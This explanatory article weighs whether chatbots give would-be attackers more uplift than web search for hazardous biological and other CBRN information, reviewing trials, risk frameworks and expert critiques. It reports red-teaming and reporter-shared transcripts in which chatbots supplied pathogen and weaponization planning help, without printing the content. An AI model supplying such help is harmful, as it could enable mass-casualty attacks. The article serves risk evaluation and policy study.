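# Do chatbots give more help than search in obtaining restricted information?

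## What is being compared

In AI safety research, uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system beyond what they could manage with other tools. The AI system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other tool is usually a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that several large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A common objection is that dangerous information is already public, so a chatbot that repeats it changes nothing. The strength of that objection depends on exactly what is being compared.

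### One repair, two tools

Suppose someone owns a tumble dryer from 2003 that turns but no longer heats. The service manual is available as a scanned PDF. A parts dealer's site has the wiring diagram, an old forum thread covers a related model, and a few videos show newer machines.

A search engine points the owner to these things. Google says its engine works in three stages: programs called crawlers follow links and download pages, an index stores an analysis of what they found, and the engine matches each query against that index. The index covers hundreds of billions of pages. The engine returns a ranked list of material that other people wrote. The owner then has to open the links, discard the videos about the wrong machine, notice that the forum thread concerns a different heating element, and find the right diagram in the PDF. The owner also has to know a term like "thermal fuse" before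 searching for it. iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides, complains that people scrub through seven videos to find the one that shows the right screw, though it says this while promoting its own app.

A chatbot returns new text. The model generates its answer from patterns learned in training on a very large body of writing, and many chatbots also search the web and build the answer on the results. The owner of a faulty dryer can write "it spins but the clothes stay cold". The chatbot may first ask whether the dryer is gas or electric, then suggest a probable fault and list steps, and then correct the list when the owner reports that the back panel looks different. iFixit's *Introducing FixBot* presents a repair chatbot that draws on 125,000 guides and a large store of PDF manuals, and can pull an answer from page 576 of one of them. iFixit says the bot makes mistakes. It gives a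 2003 dryer as an example of a machine for which no tested guide may exist, in which case the bot uses manufacturers' documents, web searches and information about similar models. A weakness of this approach is that instructions for a similar model read just as smoothly as the right ones, whereas a person looking at the manual itself can check the model number on its cover.

Chatbots and search have become harder to tell apart since researchers began comparing them. According to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), Google's AI Mode breaks a request into many related searches, writes a single response with links, and takes follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that it accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026 data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has told investors that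 the company is merging AI Mode, its AI-written summaries and traditional search into "one seamless experience", according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*. Researchers who compare chatbots with search generally mean the older kind of search, in which people find pages, videos and papers by keyword and read or watch them themselves, with no AI-written answer at the top.

### What counts as restricted

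Restricted information covers a wide range of material that lawmakers, institutions or model developers try to keep from general use because it could help someone do serious harm.

Some restricted information is secret or legally controlled, such as classified weapon designs or technical data under export controls. Neither a search engine nor a chatbot should be able to provide it. The concern with chatbots is that their training data may have accidentally included such material, or that a model might infer unpublished information.

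With personal information, the harm comes from combining facts that may each be public in a different place, such as a private person's address, workplace and daily habits.

Another kind of information is published but hazardous, such as some scientific papers, laboratory protocols and descriptions of software flaws. Anyone can read it, and it stays available because most of it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A method for growing a virus helps vaccine makers, and administrators need to know about a software flaw to fix it.

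Nearly all the controlled evidence on uplift concerns published hazardous information, and most of it comes from biology and cybersecurity. Gupta and colleagues tabulate ten earlier studies of weapons-related uplift with human participants, nine of which deal only or mainly with biology. In their own study, carried out for Amazon, 527 participants drew up plans across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and the results differed between fields. This is a reason to be cautious about applying a finding from virology to radiation, and more cautious still about applying it to stalking or leaked secrets, where the task is of a different kind.

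### Available, accessible, and to whom

Information is available if it exists somewhere the public can reach. Its accessibility depends on how much skill, time and prior knowledge a person needs to find, understand and use it. For example, if a dryer's manual is on the web as a scanned PDF, an answer on page 576 is available but barely accessible to most owners.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of whether a model made information about biological threats easier to get than the internet alone did. OpenAI assumed that plenty of this information was already online.

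Accessibility, unlike availability, depends on who is asking. A repairer with thirty years in the trade may need only five minutes with the wiring diagram, so a chatbot can save that person very little time. A first-time owner may never get as far as the diagram. Showing that information is already public therefore establishes that it is available, but not how accessible it is to a given person. A chatbot could make it more accessible by combining four scattered sources into a repair the owner can do in an afternoon, or less accessible by misleading the owner into buying a part the machine did not need.

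For this reason most of the argument is about novices, people with little or no training in the field. Each study draws the line in its own place:

- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, counted people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, and recruited from philosophy and English as well as from the sciences. (*In silico* means done on a computer.)
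- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took people with minimal laboratory experience, about half of whom came from biological fields.
- Gupta and colleagues set a floor as well as a ceiling. Outside the nuclear field, their participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. They left out complete beginners on the ground that such people could not act on the guidance they received.

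A biology undergraduate and a philosophy graduate each count as a novice under at least one of these standards. They start with different knowledge, so a chatbot may help them in quite different ways.

### Why a dangerous answer proves little

Uplift is how much better people do with a chatbot than comparable people do without one, though the word is also used more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organisations apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, while others keep it for harmful tasks. The paper also objects that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when access to a chatbot may make no difference or make people do worse. It instead proposes a template for stating results that names the people, the task, the AI access they had, the outcome that changed, the size of the change, the period, and the comparison.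 For the dryer, such a claim might read: "Among first-time repairers, access to a chatbot raised by X percentage points the share who had heat again by evening, compared with similar people who had only the web."

Uplift is the help a chatbot gives beyond what a person could get without it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the owner of a broken dryer that the thermal fuse has blown. If the first search result gave the same diagnosis, with a photograph, and a neighbour with the same dryer fixed it just as fast without a chatbot, then the chatbot's correct answer provided no uplift.

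Much of the early alarm rested on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. OpenAI acknowledged that such exercises had got threat-related information out of GPT-4 and other models, and said that this left open whether the models improved on existing resources. A screenshot of a chatbot explaining something hazardous shows that the model can produce the text, but not that the text helps someone more than an hour of searching would. Testing that requires a comparison group of people who are as similar as possible and have the same task and the same time, but no chatbot.

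By the same reasoning, even a vague or partly wrong answer can provide uplift. If it contains the words "thermal fuse", the owner now has the missing search term and can find the rest through ordinary search.

### Instead of search, or alongside it

Asking whether a chatbot gives more help than search can mean asking whether people do better with a chatbot instead of search, or whether they do better with both than with search alone. These questions can have different answers, but people often cite evidence on one as if it settled the other.

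Whether a chatbot helps as a replacement for search is a separate question from whether it helps as an addition to search. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both with a harmless task. Residents of New York and New Jersey picked a live event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they chose. Some had ordinary filters and a keyword box, some had only a chatbot, and some had both. Those with only the chatbot did worst, taking longer and placing a lower value on the event they chose. Those with both did about as well as those with filters. The chatbot-only group did worse partly because people facing an empty chat box asked only for what they imagined the catalogue contained, though those looking for a particular artist or team did just as well by chat. This was one experiment with one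 catalogue, and the ranking may not carry over to the open web, but the two questions are still separate there.

Most trials on hazardous information test whether a chatbot helps people who also have internet access. OpenAI gave one group the internet and the other the internet plus GPT-4. Hong and colleagues did the same in a laboratory setting, where participants with LLMs could also use every online resource that the internet-only group had. Research on learning and everyday searching more often tests a chatbot as a replacement for search. *Search or Chat?* (2026), for instance, assigned people either a search engine or a chatbot for reading up on debated topics.

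Giving participants a chatbot alongside search is closer to real use, because a person with bad intentions can use both, and ordinary users mostly do. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT's users also used Google, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. The same article describes a Bocconi University study in which American households that gained access to ChatGPT's search feature kept using traditional search but made about 9% fewer queries.

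If a trial finds that people with both a chatbot and web search do no better than people with web search alone, the chatbot may be useless, or it may work just as well as search but add nothing to it. The trial cannot show which. A second tool also does not always help, since people can trust it when they should not. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants with both web search and a chatbot answered 61.4% of a set of health questions correctly, against 65% in an earlier study that used the same questions and a search engine only. The gap means little because the two studies were run separately with different people. It is more troubling that participants in the newer study often grew more confident as they searched, whether or not they had the right answer.

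Either design needs a group that works without AI, which has become harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that AI built into search engines can help participants who are supposed to work without it. Zhang and colleagues told their internet-only participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written summaries. This keeps AI help out of the baseline, but fewer people search the web without AI each year.

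### Where the two views part

One view is that a chatbot mostly repackages what a competent search already finds, so it adds little risk for published information. Others argue that finding the pages was never the hard part, and that a tool that selects material, explains it and answers follow-up questions gives novices help that used to require an expert's time.

Both sides accept that much of the information is public, but they disagree about what holds people back. If the obstacle is finding and understanding the material, a chatbot should help a good deal. If it is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and can hardly put into words, better explanations may not help a novice much in the lab, and an improvement in written plans may disappear when someone tries to carry them out. The two sides also disagree about whether to worry about beginners or about half-trained people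 who are stuck on one step. They disagree about the safeguards developers add, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, and so about whether the chatbots available to the public give as much help as the ones researchers test. Finally, they disagree about how large a gain has to be before it matters. An improvement too small for a trial of a hundred people to detect might still matter if millions have access and one success would be a disaster.

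## The case that search already gives as much

The view that a chatbot adds little to search rests on four claims:

- Models learned what they know from public text, so they have no secrets to give away.
- A motivated person can find the same facts with a search engine.
- Only the risk that a chatbot adds should count against it, since people already live with the risk from search.
- Most would-be attackers fail for lack of skill, materials and organisation, which no text can supply.

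The claims about public text, search and added risk form the availability argument, that a chatbot changes little because it passes on what people could already get. The claim about skill, materials and organisation is a separate argument, which would hold even if a chatbot were the only source of the facts, just as a perfect diagnosis doesn't help a dryer owner who cannot open the machine. The availability argument doesn't depend on the claim about skill either. For example, finding a stranger's home address takes no training, but a chatbot that gives the address adds nothing if a search engine gives it just as easily.

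Evidence that chatbots explain hazardous material better than search would therefore weaken the availability argument but not the skill argument. Evidence that novices can do difficult laboratory work from written instructions would weaken only the skill argument, because those instructions might already have been online.

Sceptics often state the two arguments side by side, as in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. OpenAI applied them to different people when it assessed its o1 models. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI judged the risk limited because the models gave biology experts no new knowledge and could not replace the laboratory skills that non-experts lack. Together the arguments cover more people than either alone, since an expert can already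 find the literature and a beginner cannot act on it. But OpenAI also reported that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, so a model can evidently help someone without telling them anything new.

### Public, findable and understood

Peppin and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, reviewed the research on AI and biological risk in December 2024. They concluded that access to the LLMs then available "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with access to the internet. They also cited the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that LLMs "do not provide new information" beyond what is online.

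The review by Peppin and colleagues drew on four studies of information and planning. In one, groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how to plan an attack, and the researchers warned that LLMs would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues objected that the study had no comparison group using only the internet. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI each ran trials with such a group and found no statistically significant gain from adding an LLM. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell whether it was significant. This is limited evidence for a general conclusion, and Peppin and colleagues themselves called the research nascent and its methods limited.

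The commission's claim about new information is also weaker than it sounds. A model trained only on public text can still combine facts from several pages, or infer something that no page states. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its product, told the Times that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". His account is anecdotal, and outsiders cannot check the conversation. Still, he was describing help with questions he would not have typed into a search engine.

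Sceptics can answer that if no page states an inference, nobody may have tested it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that a non-expert would not notice. Experts can judge the protocols better, but would still have to validate them in the laboratory. This greatly reduces the value of a new combination of information for a novice, and reduces it less for someone who can spot the mistakes. However, a scientist who showed the Times a long set of instructions from Google's Deep Research tool said that they were not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

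The claim that a motivated person can find the same facts has a different weakness, since available information may not be accessible to a novice. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers the most immediate misuse risk to be "barrier reduction", in which models help users search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot their work.

Sceptics reply that someone willing to spend months on a crime can spend weeks reading. They can also point to the RAND and OpenAI trials, where any advantage from the chatbot was too small or too uncertain to reach statistical significance. This reply is convincing when the facts are on one page and the reader knows what to look for. It is less convincing when the material is scattered and the reader is new to it, because a beginner willing to spend weeks reading may still not know what to read.

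### The companies' replies

In April 2026 the Times described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with it, and asked the developers to respond. According to The Star, Google said its biology experts had found that certain chats with an earlier Gemini model contained publicly available information and were not harmful. OpenAI commented on a man in India who had consulted ChatGPT and whom police accused of plotting an attack. It said that, based on public reports, he had sought information already accessible online. OpenAI also said that the answer in a different chat did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm.

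Anthropic's reply was closer to the argument about skill. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from "what they'd need to act". The chat in question proposed something new, so it would have been hard to defend as public information. SFist's summary of the Times article reported that all three companies said the outputs reflected public information, but the article attributes that reply only to Google and OpenAI. All three did say that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm.

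None of the replies that the Times printed cites a comparison with search, so they show at most that the information was available. Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, which suggests that it did not consider every answer harmless repetition.

The companies had expressed more concern elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its models to become capable of "novice uplift", meaning that without mitigations they would let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it activated stronger protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called the decision precautionary. These statements can still be consistent with the April replies, because they concern what a model might do without safeguards, while the replies concern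 particular answers from released products. But having made them, the companies cannot use "it is already public" as a general defence of whatever a chatbot produces.

### Counting only the added risk

The idea that only added risk should count has its fullest statement in a paper about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing it:

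1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how it would happen, who would attempt it and what resources they have.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this misuse society already faces without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe the technical and legal measures that already limit it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what the models add once the existing risk and defences are clear.
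5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Ask whether people can adapt old defences or build new ones, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, including how fast models will improve.

The paper gives the example of a model that adds nothing because the biological information it provides is already on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. For several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, they concluded that research could not yet characterise the marginal risk, which is a weaker claim than saying the risk is low.

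Using this framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated detection of software flaws to be low at the time, since attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the new models too. However, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models made them much easier for non-experts to produce.

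This finding means that, even by the sceptics' own method, the existence of an older tool does not settle whether chatbots give more help, because it also matters how easily an unskilled person can use the new tool. The Wikipedia example therefore works only if the person asking the chatbot would also have found and understood the Wikipedia article.

The choice of baseline is a harder problem. The framework allows comparison with search, closed models or some other reference point. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the one before, and each of five releases raises novices' success on some task by 4 percentage points. Each release looks minor, but together they add 20 points over search. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that their method requires analysts to state the baseline, so readers will at least see the choice. To judge whether chatbots give more help than search, though,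 analysts have to keep search as the baseline.

Added risk may also not be all that matters. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to an obvious burglar is still to blame even if the shop next door sells crowbars too. Defenders of the framework can answer that it is meant to direct effort rather than assign blame, and that restricting a model that only repeats Wikipedia would inconvenience its legitimate users and protect nobody. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

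The method is still used. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal when a model replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". This is a stricter test than whether the capabilities are public. The framework also says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

### What instructions leave out

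The argument about skill applies regardless of what is online. Kapoor and colleagues say in a footnote that access to information "might not be a major barrier" to biological attacks. Peppin and colleagues develop the argument using what they call the biorisk chain, which runs from an intention and an idea, through making and testing a physical product, to releasing it. Information usually matters most near the start. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that the later steps require.

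Ouagrham-Gormley draws her evidence from the history of state weapons programmes. A Soviet institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent samples and extensive protocols to other facilities for production. The staff there could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help on site. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. Visiting scientists had to work alongside the local staff to fill gaps in the staff's knowledge, and adapting the protocol to the plant took three additional years of experiment. The resulting weapon differed from the one designed in Russia.

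She attributes the delay to tacit knowledge, which she thinks other analysts define too narrowly. They tend to treat it as laboratory tips that someone could write down with a little more effort. Some of it is, but skilled people may also do essential things without being aware of them, and others can learn these only by working beside them for a long time. A team also holds knowledge that no single member has, which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits and management affect whether people learn from one another, and a secret programme usually adopts habits that hinder this learning because it has to avoid detection.

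One objection is that a chatbot, unlike a written protocol, can respond to a description of what went wrong, as a colleague could. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* accepts that a list of instructions is unlikely to be enough, but asks how more interactive teaching, standardisation and automation might erode the barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that troubleshooting advice is still explicit information. A user without the relevant background cannot tell whether it is right, and even correct advice does not give them manual skill. Laboratory trials with novices have since begun to test this directly.

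Even if she is right, a large obstacle elsewhere does not reduce uplift to zero. Suppose that one in ten people who attempt a harmful project get the information right, and that one in a thousand of those manage everything that comes after. One attempt in 10,000 then succeeds. If a chatbot doubles the share who get the information right, two attempts in 10,000 succeed. The practical barriers keep both figures low, but the chatbot has still doubled the risk. (The numbers are invented.)

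A sceptic could make a good reply to this arithmetic: the people who get past the information stage only because of a chatbot are probably the least skilled, so far fewer than one in a thousand of them will manage the rest. But this doesn't cover a skilled person who needs help with an unfamiliar part of the work. Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that every stage of a weapons programme demands different expertise, so a specialist in one stage may be close to a novice in the next. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai who doubts that an amateur could build a virus, told the Times that he was concerned about AI in the hands of experienced actors.

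The history is also a limited guide. The Soviet plants produced weapons for a state, and somebody with a smaller aim might need fewer stages and a smaller team. In cybersecurity, a chatbot can write working code, so there may be little physical craft left to learn. The argument about skill is therefore strongest for ambitious biological projects and may not apply to other fields.

### Whether the sceptics have changed their minds

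Critics say that the sceptics' evidence became outdated. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* points out that Peppin and colleagues relied on company reports from early 2024, and that by April 2025 OpenAI was describing its models as close to its own "high risk" level. Peppin and colleagues had already written that their findings did not extend to future models, and that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of AI increasing biological risk. When Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version that June, they kept the conclusion and added a call for more expertise from biology and risk management.

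Some of the same people moved further in a report for California's governor. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote both sceptical papers, was one of its two lead writers, and several of his co-authors on those papers also contributed. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) still recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, and name search engines as an example of the technology to compare against. But they also write that evidence of foundation models contributing to weapons risks from novices "has grown", even in the few months since their March draft.

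Much of the evidence they cite falls short of their own standard. It includes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and a test on which the o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. These are reasons to expect uplift, but they don't measure how much better a novice does with the model than with a search engine.

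Ouagrham-Gormley has held to her position. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she said that new technologies, including AI, do not overcome the knowledge barrier because using them takes new expertise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the 2024 paper about open models, continue to support the marginal-risk framework in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They prefer defences that work regardless of what a model can do, and they complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI.

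## The case that a conversation gives more than search

People who think chatbots give more help than search argue that a beginner using a search engine still has to decide what to look for, choose among the results, put them together, apply them to a particular case and notice mistakes. A knowledgeable friend could do much of this, but few people have such a friend in every field, and someone planning a crime has good reason not to ask one. A chatbot can do some of what that friend would, at any hour and at almost no cost.

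*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) applied this argument to biology, predicting that LLMs would make existing knowledge and capabilities accessible to more people.

### What a chatbot can do that a list of links cannot

A chatbot can help someone who lacks the technical vocabulary. The owner of a broken dryer can say that the clothes come out cold and get back the term "thermal fuse". This saves beginners the time of learning a field's terms before they can search properly. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot said that conversation made complex terminology and a lack of prior knowledge less of an obstacle, though this was their own impression. But people who don't know the terms often don't know which facts matter either. If the dryer owner forgets to mention a burning smell, the chatbot may give a fluent answer to the wrong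 problem.

A chatbot can also combine scattered sources. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, point out that people using ordinary search often have to break a complicated question into simple ones, open several pages and make the final comparison themselves. An LLM can answer the whole question at once, which saves reading and spares a beginner from judging which pages belong together. However, a single paragraph can hide who published what and where sources disagree, which a page of search results shows.

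A manual has to cover every reader, but a chatbot can fit its answer to one person's situation. It can leave out steps that don't apply, or suggest a substitute for a tool the person doesn't have. Adapting instructions often takes more expertise than following them, as in the years of experiments at Stepnogorsk. But the more unusual the situation, the less likely anyone is to have written about it, so the chatbot may be guessing in the cases where its help would be most valuable.

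Search engines are little use for finding errors in a person's own work, because nobody has published a page about that particular mistake. A user can paste faulty code into a chatbot, or describe a repair that went wrong, and ask what to change. This could save a beginner days of being stuck, which is often when people give up. The chatbot has only the user's description to work from, though, and may "correct" a step that was right. A programmer can test the new code within seconds, but a wrong diagnosis in a laboratory might waste weeks.

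Finally, a chatbot can raise points the user did not think to ask about. It might warn the dryer owner that a blocked vent can blow the fuse, which the owner would otherwise learn only after the replacement fuse blew too. The microbiologist David Relman described this kind of help when he said that a chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. These points can also be wrong or irrelevant, and a beginner has trouble telling which ones deserve attention.

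Some evidence suggests that conversation can instead narrow what people look for. In Allu and Kagan's live-events experiment, chatbot-only users saw results that reflected what they already had in mind, which Allu and Kagan call an "echo chamber". Those users also often settled for one of the first suggestions and took 26% longer than the other groups. But the people who did better had a menu of categories, which an ordinary web search box doesn't offer either.

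### A class of students and a set of transcripts

The best-known early attempt to show these mechanisms at work with hazardous information was a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of three or four people without scientific training. Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, could help non-experts cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses, explained in general terms how laboratories produce them, and directed the students to published protocols.

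Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The students in their study started without the right terms, and each answer gave them the next question to ask. According to the paper, the students reached the same protocols an expert would have chosen.

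The exercise cannot support such a strong conclusion. The paper describes it as "a qualitative classroom exercise", without pre-registration or detailed records. Students could use search engines on their own devices. As Peppin and colleagues objected, no group worked with search alone, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots contributed to what the groups found. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risks beforehand. The exercise ended at the planning stage, and Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots could not yet walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, though they blamed this mostly on how little is publicly known about which viruses could do so.

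In the same exercise, the chatbots left out an essential requirement for making one of the viruses they discussed. The scientists who wrote the paper noticed the omission, but a student relying on the answer probably would not have. However, according to the paper, the published protocols were so detailed that students hardly needed a chatbot to take them through the steps. If so, the chatbots helped mainly by leading beginners to the right document, which was available to anyone who knew to look for it.

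Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer and the paper's senior author, later supplied many of the chats behind the New York Times investigation of April 2026, so the class exercise and the Times transcripts are not fully independent evidence. The investigation, as reprinted by The Star, also describes a 2023 demonstration in which Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with assembling a dangerous pathogen, judged its instructions accurate, and packed the unassembled materials in a box that a colleague took to a White House meeting. The demonstration showed that the instructions made sense to a genetic engineer, but not how useful they would have been to someone without his training.

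The Times gave the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine a plan. He said experienced actors often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. Such specialists in making viruses are close to novices at weaponizing them.

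Transcripts judged by experts have no control group doing the same task without the chatbot, and the companies did not provide that comparison in their replies. An expert can judge whether an answer is accurate and looks dangerous, but not whether a beginner would have asked such good questions. The chats were also selected, and the article does not report how many other attempts produced nothing of interest.

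### The two tools on ordinary questions

Researchers have compared chatbots and search directly on shopping, politics and health. Spatharioti and colleagues asked 90 people in the United States to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every task had a correct answer. Some used a search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that returned a written answer.

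People with the LLM's written answers took 1.6 minutes per task on average, against 3.4 minutes for people with links. On four easy tasks the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fifth task involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, and only 47% of the LLM group chose correctly, against 93% of the search group. The researchers picked that task to see what happens when the model is wrong, so the result doesn't show how often it is wrong.

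Of the 51 participants with the LLM, 30 asked a single question on the last task. Twenty-three of them received a wrong answer, and all 23 accepted it. The 11 who sent four or more queries all got correct answers, probably because they asked for each measurement separately, much as they would with a search engine. Afterwards, the LLM and search groups rated their tools equally reliable. Over-trust depends partly on how a tool presents its answers. In a second experiment with 120 people and an older model, highlighting the model's low-confidence figures raised accuracy on a similar trick question from 26% to between 53% and 58%.

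The LLM tool could not hold a conversation, so this experiment compared written answers with links and could not test follow-up questions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used chatbots that could hold a conversation. The researchers asked 1,147 people in the UK to look into topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine without AI summaries. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and they improved by almost the same amount. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes and the search group about 20.

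In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey likewise found that Americans learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, though those who used ChatGPT directly understood the material better. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarizes several other comparisons as showing that chatbots take less effort but don't produce significantly better results. In one, people felt more successful with Bing's chatbot than with its search engine but performed no better.

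### When the model knows and the user does not

The result that counts most against the view that conversation helps comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

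When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the LLM users. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do, even though most people in every group chose wrongly, which left plenty of room for a chatbot to improve on search.

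Bean and colleagues traced the loss to the conversations. When people described the case themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, which suggests that users had left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also often failed to pick out the right suggestion when they received it. Only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly better.

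Some of the models' errors were also serious. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The first mechanism on the list, answering someone who lacks the vocabulary, depends on the person giving a usable description, and people in this study often didn't.

The best evidence for conversation comes from a political experiment in which Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a traditional digital voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. The chatbot improved people's answers to in-depth questions and made them less overconfident. Less informed voters also felt that getting information took less effort. Since both groups used official guide material, the experiment comes close to testing accessibility while holding availability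 fixed. But a guide is only one document, so the result does not show that the chatbot would have helped more than a search of the whole web.

Easier access can also leave people with a weaker grasp of the subject. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report that people who learned from LLM summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. According to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, 1,501 people then rated advice that participants had written after using one tool or the other. The raters didn't know which tool each writer had used, and they found the advice based on LLMs less helpful and less informative. Melumad and Yun suspect that LLMs may be less useful than search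 for learning how to do things. That would be a handicap in a long technical project, although a person with a chatbot can go back and ask again.

### From ordinary questions to restricted ones

The lesson from the medical study probably applies to restricted information too. Users can fail to get an answer that a model is able to give, so a model's high score on a virology test doesn't show that a novice using it will do well. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with LLM-simulated ones. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to real people's. Developers therefore can't measure how much a chatbot helps novices without testing real novices.

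People seeking restricted information probably over-trust chatbots too, and this may do them more damage. A shopper can check with a dealer and a patient can check with a doctor, but someone working in secret has fewer people to ask, so an error the chatbot states confidently could end the project.

Equal accuracy on ordinary questions may not mean equal help with hard ones. In the car experiment, people using links were already right 92% of the time on the easy tasks, so a chatbot could add at most eight points. Difficult projects also have many steps, so a small difference in accuracy on a short task, in either direction, could become a large one over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a person with search has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance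 rises to about 35%. If the chatbot's confident errors lower it to 70%, the overall chance falls to about 3%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody goes back to fix a mistake.

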